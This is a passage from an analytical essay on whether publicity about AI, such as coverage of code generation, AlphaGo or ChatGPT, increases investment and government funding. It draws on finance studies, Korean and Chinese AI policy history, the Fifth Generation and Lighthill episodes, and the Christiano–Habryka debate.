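The claim could still be true, since some things really would have happened anyway. But anyone who relies on it should say how much money would have come without the publicity, and by when. "Someone would have funded code generation eventually" is so vague that it is nearly useless. A more useful claim, because it could be wrong, is "Without the publicity, investment by the end of 2024 would have been within 10 per cent of what it was."

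A long delay between feasibility and funding would count against the view that the money would have come anyway. A fair test has to date feasibility by something other than the funding itself, such as a score on HumanEval or regular use by a company's own staff. At GitHub, at least, the development came first and the press coverage followed. If GitHub's developers had instead used Copilot every day for three years while the company refused to pay for its development, and the money had then arrived within weeks of a burst of coverage, it would be hard to maintain that publicity made no difference.

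The claim would also be weaker if funding followed publicity while progress was flat. If press coverage tripled and investment doubled in a year when test scores and customers' spending didn't change, attention would be the obvious explanation. There was no such case in the months before Not Relevant's post. Copilot, Codex and AlphaCode all appeared between June 2021 and February 2022, and each brought technical progress and publicity at the same time.

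## Do investors respond to attention itself?

The history of Copilot, Codex and AlphaCode cannot show the effect of publicity alone, but research on other kinds of investment comes closer to isolating that effect. Newspapers sometimes give one investment far more attention than another that is almost identical, and economists can then compare how much money investors put into each.

### The tenth fund and the eleventh

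A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them in shares or bonds. From 1994 the Wall Street Journal published a quarterly list called "Category Kings". It contained the ten funds with the highest returns over the previous twelve months in each of several categories, such as funds that buy shares in large companies. *WSJ Category Kings* (Kaniel and Parham, 2017) compared the funds that came tenth, and so appeared in the newspaper, with those that came eleventh.

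Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The best funds in a category differ from the worst in many ways besides press coverage, but the tenth and eleventh are nearly alike, and which one finishes tenth is largely luck. A fund in tenth place at the start of the last day had more than a 25 per cent chance of falling off the list by the end. If the flow of new money drops sharply between tenth place and eleventh, but not between other neighbouring ranks, the list is probably the reason.

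Kaniel and Parham found such a drop. In the quarter after publication, the tenth fund took in about 31 per cent more new money than the eleventh, a difference of 2.2 percentage points, or about $11 million for a fund with assets of $500 million. No other rank showed a similar drop. The effect was about seven times as large as the usual effect of better performance on new money.

The list gave readers no new information, because the returns were already public and anyone could have compiled the same ranking a few days earlier. In the months between the quarterly lists, the Journal printed similar tables in its back pages, and the tenth fund gained no advantage over the eleventh. So the advantage depended on where the newspaper printed the ranking. This comparison is about as close as anyone has come to separating attention from information.

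Reuter (2014), in *Discussion of "WSJ Category Kings"*, commented on an early draft that covered 12 categories from 2000 to 2012. He was largely convinced that luck decided which fund came tenth, but thought it unclear why readers responded to the list. It may have saved them the trouble of searching, which is how Bostrom's attention hazard works. Or they may have taken a place on the list as the Journal's endorsement and drawn a conclusion, even if a mistaken one, about the fund's quality.

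Reuter also showed a monthly table from September 2004 that ranked funds by their returns since January, whereas the quarterly list used the past twelve months. The back-page tables therefore gave somewhat different information, as well as being less prominent. Kaniel and Parham found that funds on the list went on to advertise more, so some of the extra 31 per cent may have come from the advertisements. Advertising is publicity too, but a mention in the Journal without the later advertising would presumably have brought in less.

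Fund managers behaved as if they knew about the effect. A fund that climbed from eleventh to tenth gained 2.5 percentage points in new money, while one that slid from eleventh to twentieth lost only 0.8 points. Funds near the cutoff therefore had a reason to gamble, and Kaniel and Parham found that they began to invest less like their competitors in the last month before the ranking.

Buying a mutual fund is very different from making a venture investment. Mutual fund buyers choose among thousands of funds, often in an afternoon, and probably consider only the few they have heard of. Venture capitalists also have to decide which companies to look at, so prominence could help a company get a first meeting. But they then spend weeks or months checking the product and the accounts, and they don't invest in a company that fails those checks, even if it is prominent.

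### Telling investors something they didn't know

News coverage can also affect how companies raise and invest money. Guo, Macaulay and Song (2025), in *The (Mis)Allocation of Corporate News*, matched 385,698 articles in the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and USA Today with the accounts of 18,809 American companies from 1990 to 2021. Companies were more likely to issue new shares and to invest heavily in the quarters after newspapers wrote about them, but the effects were small. After a large increase in coverage (one standard deviation), the chance that a company would issue shares rose by at most 0.25 percentage points, and the chance of a surge in investment by 0.5 points.

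Journalists write about companies that are already busy, so Guo and colleagues removed articles that discussed a company's financing or investment. The relationship remained. They also used newspaper strikes in France, where these are more common, because a strike reduces news about every company at once for reasons unrelated to any one company's plans. Engelberg and Parsons had used bad weather similarly. According to Reuter's description of their work, articles in local newspapers drove local share trading unless the weather held up delivery.

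French companies that issued shares in a quarter with a media strike invested 14 per cent less over the following year than those that issued shares in other quarters. The gap was largest for the companies that newspapers had previously covered most, as one would expect if they had relied on the press to reach investors. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the American figures, but it isn't conclusive. A company that sells shares during a strike, rather than waiting a few weeks, may be in trouble, and newspaper strikes may coincide with wider unrest that discourages investment.

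Guo and colleagues think that coverage works by informing investors, because Twitter mentions had no similar relationship with share issues or investment. They argue that if reminding investors of a company were enough, Twitter mentions should have had a similar effect. They also point out that coverage was associated with more share issues but not more borrowing. Shareholders need to know a company's prospects in some detail, whereas lenders mostly need to know that it can repay them.

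The argument from borrowing seems stronger than the one from Twitter. A passing mention on Twitter may not be prominent enough to have an effect, since the back-page fund tables had none either, while the quarterly list had a large one. Research on companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time also suggests that attention matters more than the Twitter evidence implies. American rules restrict what a company can say in this period, so much of the press coverage contains no real news. According to *The Long-Run Role of the Media*, companies with more of this coverage nevertheless had higher long-term values and more institutional shareholders. Colaco, de Cesari and Hegde, in *Retail investor attention and IPO valuation*, similarly found higher initial valuations where more people had searched for the company on Google before the first pricing. But people search for companies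 that look promising, and neither comparison isolates the effect of attention as well as the one between the tenth and eleventh funds.

For code generation, the most useful finding in *The (Mis)Allocation of Corporate News* may be that small companies' investment responded most to news coverage. The largest tenth of companies received more than 85 per cent of the coverage, but their investment hardly changed afterwards because they could already pay for whatever they wanted to do. If an article would help a small company to sell shares and invest $5 million more, an article about a rich company that already had the money it needed would add nothing to total investment.

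Guo and colleagues estimate the size of this problem with a model of the economy. In the model, giving a tenth of news coverage to the companies that would benefit most recovers half of the output that the economy loses because investors know too little. The exact fraction depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Microsoft could pay for Copilot without press coverage, but Kite depended on outside investors and might have benefited from an article that reached the right people.

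### The press that venture capitalists read

The link between press coverage and investment may depend on the type of publication. *No News Is Bad News* (Petkova, Rindova and Gupta, 2013) studied 398 information technology start-ups. Those that did more to explain themselves to outsiders, and in more varied ways, received more attention from the specialist press, and start-ups with more specialist coverage had raised more venture capital. Coverage in the general press had no such relationship with funding.

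We would expect this of investors who know their industry. A partner in a software fund already knows what a national newspaper reports about software, but might still learn about a new company from a trade publication. Not Relevant wanted to reach programmers and security professionals, who read some of the same publications as software investors. Investors would be more likely to notice a campaign aimed at those readers than one aimed at the general public, although a warning about code generation as a whole wouldn't point them to any particular company.

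A later study suggests that the number of articles may matter less than their content. Toschi, in *The role of media memorability in facilitating startups' access to venture capital funding*, used data on 197 British micro- and nanotechnology start-ups that received funding between 1995 and 2004. "Memorability" means how firmly press coverage fixes a company's name in relevant investors' minds. It depends on how distinctive the company appears in the news and how closely the coverage connects it with other industry topics. More memorable start-ups did better with venture capitalists. But the sample excluded start-ups that never found a backer, and an unusual product will make a company both distinctive in the news and attractive to investors.

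Funding can also lead to press coverage. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Venture Capital Improves the Market Value of Firms that Go Public* (2016) describes research finding that, in the two months before companies went public, journalists wrote more about those with venture backing than about others, and more about those with well-known backers than about those with obscure ones. Coverage and funding may therefore be related in the start-up studies partly because funding led to coverage. None of those studies had anything like the cutoff at tenth place to rule this out.

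### A new name and the same business

In the late 1990s some companies drew attention to themselves by adding "dotcom" to their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that their shares rose about 74 per cent more than expected over the ten days around the announcement of the new name. The gain was about the same whether a company did a lot of business on the internet or very little, and it didn't fade afterwards.

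Companies that already did most of their business on the internet gained about as much from a new name as other companies did, which suggests that investors were buying the association with the internet. A new name may be a sign that managers plan to move the business online, and real plans would justify a higher share price. If investors had been responding to such plans, companies already known to be online should have gained less. Rau now says that when an industry is fashionable, investors "go crazy" and buy companies with only the faintest link to it.

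The press can create associations of this kind too. *Media Attention and Stock Categorization* covers five summer Olympics and the companies that journalists named as likely to benefit from them. After a city won its bid, these companies' shares rose and fell together more than before, and they did better than those of similar companies. They moved together less once the games were over. Investors seem to have started treating "Olympic shares" as a category, although journalists presumably also picked some companies that really stood to gain.

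A higher share price does not by itself bring a company new investment. When someone buys shares in a renamed company on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner of the shares, and the company benefits only if it then issues new shares at the higher price. The renamed companies also depended on existing excitement about the internet, so their 74 per cent measures what it was worth to join a fashionable field but does not explain how the field became fashionable.

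### When a new AI model comes out

There is less research of this kind on AI, and the most careful work concerns government bonds. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at the yields on US government bonds, the returns investors get for lending to the government. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should rise if investors expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone, because in both cases they have less reason to save for the future.

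Yields fell instead, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the fall lasted about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for the number of different bonds tested, falls as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time in the three weeks before and after each release, and about 13 per cent of the time over six weeks before and after. The evidence for a short-lived effect is therefore reasonably good, but a longer one could easily be chance. Yields on companies' bonds also fell in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only the releases of 2023 and 2024.

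A model release brings both news and publicity, but some details suggest that the bond market responded to the news. Andrews and Farboodi divided the 30 releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. All 30 were flagship models from leading companies, so if publicity alone moved yields, the disappointing models should have moved them too. However, the impressive models may have received more coverage, and Andrews and Farboodi did not compare how much coverage each group received.

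The timing supports the same conclusion. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when most people could not yet have read about the launch. Some outside experts had access to models before the public did, and what they learned may have reached investors.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, makes it even harder to explain the falls by attention alone. It separates closed models, which only their makers can run, from "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields fell around the releases of closed models and rose around those of open ones. Publicity that only made people think about AI would be unlikely to move yields in opposite directions depending on the licence.

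Nobody has settled why yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi consider whether investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about a catastrophe. Other economists suggest that AI will enrich people who save a lot and prefer safe assets, or that it will improve the government's finances. None of these explanations directly implies more investment in AI. Lower yields do make borrowing cheaper, but they do so for hotels as much as for data centres, and a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would save a company that borrows $10 billion only about $10 million a year.

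Start-ups are closer to the subject than bonds. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares new companies before and after the release of ChatGPT, in places with and without an AI patent filed between 2010 and 2019. The comparison helps remove the effects of economy-wide changes. But ChatGPT both drew attention to AI and gave founders a tool that could do some of their work, and people in places with AI patents were probably better at using it. A difference between the two kinds of place would not show how much of the change was due to publicity.

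### One company's gain and a field's

Suppose the tenth and eleventh funds each have $500 million in assets. After the list appears, the tenth attracts $47 million of new money and the eleventh $36 million. The table shows two different ways this could have happened. The figures are invented, but the gap is the one Kaniel and Parham found.

| | Tenth fund | Eleventh fund | Both funds |
|---|---|---|---|
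| If the list adds money: without the list | $36m | $36m | $72m |
| If the list adds money: with the list | $47m | $36m | $83m |
| If the list moves money: without the list | $41.5m | $41.5m | $83m |
| If the list moves money: with the list | $47m | $36m | $83m |

Regression discontinuity measures only the gap between the tenth fund, which made the list, and the eleventh, which didn't. An $11 million gap could mean that savers invested $11 million they would otherwise have spent or kept in the bank. It could also mean that $5.5 million that would have gone to the eleventh fund went to the tenth, leaving the total unchanged. Reuter raised this problem when he suggested measuring each fund's share of the new money in its category, in case the funds were competing for the same investors. Kaniel and Parham found that other funds run by the same company also gained, so the listed fund wasn't simply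 taking money from them, but it may still have been taking money from competitors.

Most of the research on start-ups has the same limit. If a well-publicised coding company raises $50 million from a fund that would otherwise have backed its rival, publicity has changed which company gets the money without increasing total investment in code generation. That matters a great deal to the two companies, but Not Relevant's concession and the reply that the investment would have happened anyway were both about the field as a whole.

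*Hot Markets, Sociocognitive Cues, and New Market Entry* (Lo, Xu and Park, 2024) uses the full record of American venture capital investments from 1990 to 2016 to examine when firms invested in industries unrelated to any they had backed before. Firms were more likely to do this when the whole market was booming, but they also took cues from the news media and from other investors they knew. Newcomers of this kind are the investors whom an attention hazard should draw into code generation, and the study found that the press has some influence on them.

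Newcomers may only have moved their money from another kind of AI, though. Journalists also write more about an industry when it is doing well, so some of the firms that seemed to respond to the news may have been responding to the industry's progress instead.

Que and Zhang's *Money Chasing Hot Industries?* (2021) studies attention to whole industries. According to a summary by CUFE, the Beijing university where Zhang teaches, it measures attention by the number of searches on Baidu, China's main search engine. When searches about an industry rose, venture capitalists then valued companies in that industry more highly. The valuations later fell back, and investments made when attention was high performed worse. If the searches had reflected real progress, one would expect the higher valuations to last. The effect was weaker when several investors shared a deal or experienced investors took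 part, as is usual in the largest AI deals.

The poor results might instead come from investors taking bigger risks when money is plentiful. More failures would then be expected, and wouldn't prove that anyone overpaid. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* reports that start-ups first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but that those that did were worth more and had more patents. This held even for start-ups backed by the most experienced investors. If the same happens in AI, a boom would most help the ideas that cautious investors avoid, which in April 2022 were systems meant to write whole software projects.

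Que and Zhang measured prices, so their result is good evidence that attention to an industry can make investors pay more for stakes in its companies. It is weaker evidence that the industry receives more investment in total, since founders may sell smaller stakes at the higher prices.

Research on the internet boom gives the most direct reason to doubt that publicity has a large effect on a whole field. In *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2009), Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues read 171,488 news items about 458 recently listed internet companies and 458 similar companies in other industries, and classed each item as good, neutral or bad news. Between January 1997 and the market's peak in March 2000, the internet companies' shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the others. The coverage could explain only 2.9 per cent of this difference, or about 48 points.

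Journalists covered internet companies more favourably while prices were rising and more harshly while they were falling, so simply comparing headlines with share prices would have suggested that the press had a much larger effect. But Bhattacharya and colleagues counted articles about 458 particular companies, which would not capture the effect on someone who bought internet shares because everyone at work was talking about the internet. The 2.9 per cent, which again concerns share prices, is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of company news but probably too low for publicity as a whole.

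A study could measure AI funding directly, but it would have to choose its figures carefully. People often describe the AI boom by AI's share of all venture capital, which can rise even when AI funding does not. If AI start-ups receive $40 billion out of $400 billion in one year and $40 billion out of $200 billion in the next, their share doubles. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) show in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* that when only the share is available, no statistical adjustment can recover the cause of a change. They study hiring in Europe, but the argument applies to any share.

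Even the totals would be hard to use, because very large deals make up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. Bertamini and colleagues point out that when a few cases account for most of the variation, adding more small ones does little to help detect an effect. A study of this kind could easily find no relationship between publicity and total AI funding even if publicity had added billions.

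## Public demonstrations and government funding

Governments may respond to publicity more readily than investors do. A minister who ignores something the whole country watched on television has to explain this to voters, rather than to the few clients a venture capitalist answers to after missing a new technology. Governments also publish budgets, so researchers can sometimes compare their promises with what they were already spending. The clearest case is South Korea, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016.

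### The week of the match

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March and finished the match on 15 March with four wins out of five. On 17 March the South Korean government announced it would spend 1 trillion won on AI over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that several companies were setting up a research institute near Seoul and that the government would pay for its core projects. President Park Geun-hye also created a council of officials and industry experts to coordinate research.

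Park said that the match had influenced her. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, which relays a report in Nature, quotes her as calling the country "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The match made AI a familiar term among the general public, according to Sung and Hwang's *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (2017). Korean academics also took notice, publishing 474 papers with AI as a keyword in 2016, up from 88 the year before.

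DeepMind had already described how AlphaGo worked in a Nature paper in January 2016, which also reported its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. South Korea announced its trillion won of funding only after AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March. Lee was a far stronger player than Fan, so the March match was evidence of technical progress, but a specialist could have learned most of what mattered from the paper. The match mainly added an audience, so attention very likely had some influence on the timing of the announcement.

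### How much of the trillion was new

The government was already paying for AI research before the match. Lee Dong-wook's 2016 study of priorities for AI spending puts that year's budget at 135.2 billion won. Lee worked at KISTEP, a state institute that helps plan research spending. If the trillion won included the 2016 budget, 864.8 billion won remained for the next four years, or about 216 billion a year. That is 60 per cent more than in 2016, a substantial rise but much smaller than it appears from the headline figure.

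The amount of new money depends on what the government would have spent without the match. If it had repeated the 2016 budget every year, it would have spent 676 billion won by the end of 2020, so 324 billion of the trillion won pledged would be new. (A slightly higher figure for the 2016 budget, 138.8 billion won, gives 306 billion.) But Lee Dong-wook forecast that the budget would have grown by about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the five-year total would have been 744 billion, so about 256 billion, roughly a quarter of the pledge, would be new. His forecast is only a rough guide because he made it after the match, from a single year's figures.

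Some of the apparent increase in AI funding may have come from relabelling existing projects. Lee Dong-wook writes that after the announcement, ministries and companies competed fiercely for the research funds, and some added a superficial layer of AI to projects they already had. Renaming a robotics project "AI robotics", for example, would raise the AI budget without changing the work.

His breakdown of the 2016 budget also shows how loosely the government used the term. Machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won, about 2 per cent of the total, while brain science received 47.6 billion. The experts he surveyed thought machine learning was the most important core technology, and he recommended spending much of the extra money on it. So the match could have changed what kind of AI the government paid for even if the total had stayed the same.

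In August 2016 the government added an AI project worth 768 billion won to its list of national priorities. Combining this with the trillion won would probably count some of the money twice.

### Plans from before the match

South Korea's five-year research programme built on earlier policy work, since a government can't design such a programme in two days. From August to December 2015, Oh, Yoon and colleagues (2015), at a state electronics institute, prepared a report on national competitiveness in AI for the country's science advisory council. One of the team then wrote *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016), which proposed long-term basic research, help for companies and more training. Kim submitted it on 15 February 2016, more than three weeks before the first game.

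Korea had other reasons to spend on AI. Zhang (2016), in *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, connects the science ministry's new AI programmes with the "Creative Economy", a general policy of the Park government, and says that the Korean IT industry was investing in AI to stay competitive. According to Gizmodo, the research institute was reportedly already in the works, and AlphaGo's victory sped it up.

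This doesn't show that the trillion would have come anyway. Many proposals from government advisers are never funded, and ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published two days before the announcement, described existing state and corporate research as small compared with that of foreign competitors. Officials plausibly had a half-finished plan, and the match gave them a good opportunity to ask for money. If so, publicity brought the institute forward by some months and may have made the programme bigger, but it didn't create the interest in AI.

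### What the government went on to spend

Nobody seems to have published a full account of how the trillion won was spent. For 2016, a broader total for government-funded AI research projects is about eleven times the 135.2 billion won budget.

| Year | Research spending on AI, broad count (trillion won) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.76 | +9% |
| 2014 | 0.90 | +19% |
| 2015 | 1.24 | +37% |
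| 2016 | 1.49 | +20% |
| 2017 | 1.80 | +21% |
| 2018 | 2.02 | +12% |
| 2019 | 2.36 | +17% |

The fastest growth in the table came in 2015, the year before the AlphaGo match. Spending grew by an average of 19 per cent a year from 2011 to 2016 and 17 per cent a year from 2016 to 2019. The 2017 budget, the first the government drew up after the match, rose by about as much as the 2016 budget. If relabelled projects inflated the later figures, the true growth after the match was even slower.

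The same trend makes the pledge look less generous. If the narrower budget of 135.2 billion won had also grown by 19 per cent a year, it would have totalled 987 billion won by the end of 2020, and the government could have promised a trillion without changing its plans. That assumption is extreme, since the narrower budget may have been growing much more slowly. But the estimate of new money still depends heavily on the comparison, ranging from about a third of the pledge to almost nothing.

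The match could still have had some effect on spending. An extra 256 billion won over four years is 64 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of the broad count for 2017, and an increase of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Growth might also have slowed without the match. If spending had grown by 10 per cent a year from 2016, it would have reached only about 1.98 trillion won in 2019, nearly 0.4 trillion less than it did. But spending didn't jump until 2020, when the total passed 3 trillion won. If the match had transformed Korean research spending, there should have been a jump in 2017.

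In 2017 South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quoted Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor, who thought there had been "little change" so far, although the government and companies had at least started to see that AI mattered. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* reports an investment of 20.2 billion won in AI projects shared with companies, and a plan to train 6,500 experts in new industries. It adds that the drive continued after Park's removal from office because her successor, Moon Jae-in, took it over.

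A ten-year retrospective in ZDNet Korea (2026) compares the response to cramming for an exam. Ministries rushed to set up AI budgets and companies to set up AI departments, but they wanted visible applications quickly and had too few researchers. Many companies spent heavily, got little for it and became sceptical of AI. If this account is right, some of the early enthusiasm may have reduced later investment in the field. The government did not publish a full national AI strategy until December 2019.

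Far larger sums came later. ZDNet Korea's second article in the series (2026) calls the response to AlphaGo temporary. It gives the AI budget for 2026 as 9.9 trillion won and attributes it to ChatGPT, DeepSeek's cheap Chinese model and competition between countries. In November 2026 President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won for the following year, nearly double, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget* (2026). That sum also covers large projects in semiconductors and robotics, so it isn't comparable with the trillion won of 2016. The AlphaGo match is unlikely to explain any of this later funding.

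### China's plan of 2017

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China. In July China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The plan did not commit the government to spending that amount.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on science. Other accounts give this some support. Fortune (2016) reported in late March 2016, about two weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, that Chinese Go and AI associations had held a forum on the "AlphaGo War between Man and Machine", and that a Chinese team meant to challenge the program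 by the end of the year. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of the Chinese military and AI, also describes the Seoul match as a turning point for the country's strategists.

But AI had entered Chinese policy by July 2015, when the State Council included it among the priorities of "Internet Plus", a programme for modernising industry with digital technology. Slides by the Korean software policy institute SPRi list a three-year Chinese plan for AI from May 2016. AI Impacts, a research group, says that China also aimed that year to create an AI market worth about $15 billion (roughly 100 billion yuan) by 2018. The first target in the 2017 plan, 150 billion yuan by 2020, therefore continued existing policy.

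The match against Ke Jie could have had little influence on the contents of the larger plan, which was published only eight weeks after the match ended. The Seoul match is more likely to have had an influence, because it came before the plan of May 2016 and more than a year before the larger one. SPRi also lists a new Japanese council on AI strategy in April 2016 and an American research plan in October, and Chinese officials could read about both. AlphaGo may have prompted all of these, or rapid progress in machine learning may have prompted both the governments and DeepMind to act.

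Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) places the plan in a long series of state technology programmes and stresses that companies, local governments and separate ministries were pursuing their own interests in AI. On this view, a shock in Beijing would explain less of the spending than the phrase "Sputnik moment" implies. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority, but there is no good estimate of how much spending this added.

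### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

Other governments responded to Japan's plan for Fifth Generation computers before there was any machine to demonstrate. Japan's trade ministry presented the project to foreign visitors at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and started work in 1982. It wanted to build computers that could use many processors at once to reason logically, and could understand ordinary language. Over about a decade, it spent more than 50 billion yen, or some $400 million.

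The British sent a delegation to the conference, and a government committee under John Alvey, an executive at British Telecom, recommended a national programme the following year. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. DARPA, the American military research agency, started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate in their history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), that the initiative added $1 billion to the agency's spending on computer research by 1993. The two programmes cost far more public money than the project they responded to.

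Both countries had their own reasons to spend. DARPA had supported AI since the 1960s, and Roland and Shiman trace the initiative largely to the ideas of Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and wanted to advance chips, computers and AI software together. The Japanese threat helped win Congress's support for the plan. In Britain, the programme covered AI, chip design, software engineering and the way people use computers, and officials were already worried about the country's weak computer industry.

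This is probably the strongest historical case against the view that publicity is harmless. The Fifth Generation machines did not yet work, so American and British officials could not have been responding to technical success. They feared falling behind Japan, which had recently overtaken their countries in cars and electronics. However, none of the programmes lasted beyond 1993 in its original form. The programmes disappointed people who had expected thinking machines, but they funded useful work on computing and trained many researchers.

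### The Lighthill report

Attention can also come before funding cuts. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess research in AI. His report, published in 1973, divided the field into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a middle category, centred on robots, that was supposed to link the two. He thought well enough of the first two but considered the middle category a failure. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly.

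The BBC televised a debate between Lighthill and three defenders of the field, including John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Public funding for AI then shrank, and substantial research continued at only a few British universities. Historians of AI often blame Lighthill for this "AI winter", the field's term for a period of low funding.

It is doubtful that publicity caused the cuts. The council decided the grants and had the report before the public did, so it could have made the same cuts without a broadcast debate. It may also have partly decided already. In *What is science for?* (2020) the historian Jon Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. He also argues that Lighthill's criticisms came from a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time, but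 Lighthill's report had little to do with that. The fall followed disappointing results and a law that required military research to have a clearer military purpose.

The Lighthill report's effect on funding didn't last. Ten years later, the British government was funding AI again through the Alvey Programme, under the cautious name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Fear of Japanese competition evidently outweighed any influence Lighthill still had.

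Lighthill's example gives people who warn about code generation little reason to hope that their warnings will reduce funding. He told the council that the technology didn't work, whereas Not Relevant argued that code generation would work dangerously well. A government that believes this has a reason to regulate the technology but also a reason to want it.

### A Go champion and a coding assistant

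Governments can announce funding quickly because they don't have to spend it yet. South Korea made its announcement two days after the last game, but its research institute didn't open until October, and a broader plan followed in December. Measuring the match's effect by the date and size of the announcement would make the response look faster and larger than the actual spending. Private funding announcements are usually better evidence, because a company that reports a $1 billion round has generally found investors who have agreed to pay.

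Few products could attract as much public attention as the Seoul match. Go is a source of national pride in South Korea, and Lee Sedol, one of the country's best-known players, lost to a foreign company's program. The result was also easy for anyone to understand. GitHub Copilot did not compete against a well-known person, and voters who did not program would hardly have noticed its launch.

The match also made Korean officials more aware of AI. Park Dae-keun, an economist, told the South China Morning Post that the government "didn't pay much attention" to AI before it. Software investors in 2022 already knew about code generation and could look at sales and usage before deciding, whereas a government funding basic research has no customers to consult and must rely more on its impression of what matters.

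A warning about code generation would be more like the Korean case if it described a foreign country's lead and reached people who had never used the tools. Officials who plan defence or industrial policy are more likely than programmers to be such people. The Fifth Generation suggests that this audience may fund a technology before anyone has made it work, and in April 2022 nobody had made AI that could write whole software projects.

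## How much investment did ChatGPT add?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it soon drew more attention to AI than any earlier system, including AlphaGo. Within two months, two people concerned with AI safety were arguing publicly about how much investment it had caused, and both eventually gave figures.

One was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Critics thought such work made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

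One of those critics, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this to RLHF.

### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano thought that if his group had not developed RLHF, others would have done so or found something nearly as good. He expected that training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy for ordinary people to use, whereas OpenAI had offered earlier models mainly to software developers.

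He made a similar argument about the publicity. Most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and they saw it all at once when ChatGPT came out. He wrote that this gap between perception and ability "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Habryka wanted evidence from companies that had no connection with Christiano's old team. He said that Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory to set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it didn't count because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, though it was more than two years. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. But Schulman also worked at OpenAI and, according to Habryka, cared about safety, so he might have held back if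 someone had persuaded him that RLHF would bring in money.

Habryka had overlooked DeepMind. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. That supports Christiano's view that others would have used the method. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started Christiano's old team at OpenAI, helped develop Sparrow, so Habryka could have discounted it for the same reason he discounted Anthropic. Christiano's argument about publicity is stronger. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if he was right about GPT-4, the public would have waited only until then. The wait might have been longer if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers.

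Even if a perfect substitute for ChatGPT would have arrived later, ChatGPT still had some effect on investment. Christiano accepted this and suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He objected to treating $10 billion as money that nobody would otherwise have spent.

### Two to five per cent

Christiano then asked Habryka to estimate global investment in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. To have added $10 billion, ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 per cent of the variation due to products, which Habryka found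 easy to believe of the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion on top of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and he was "probably happy to agree" with that.

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, on top of existing staffs of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total.

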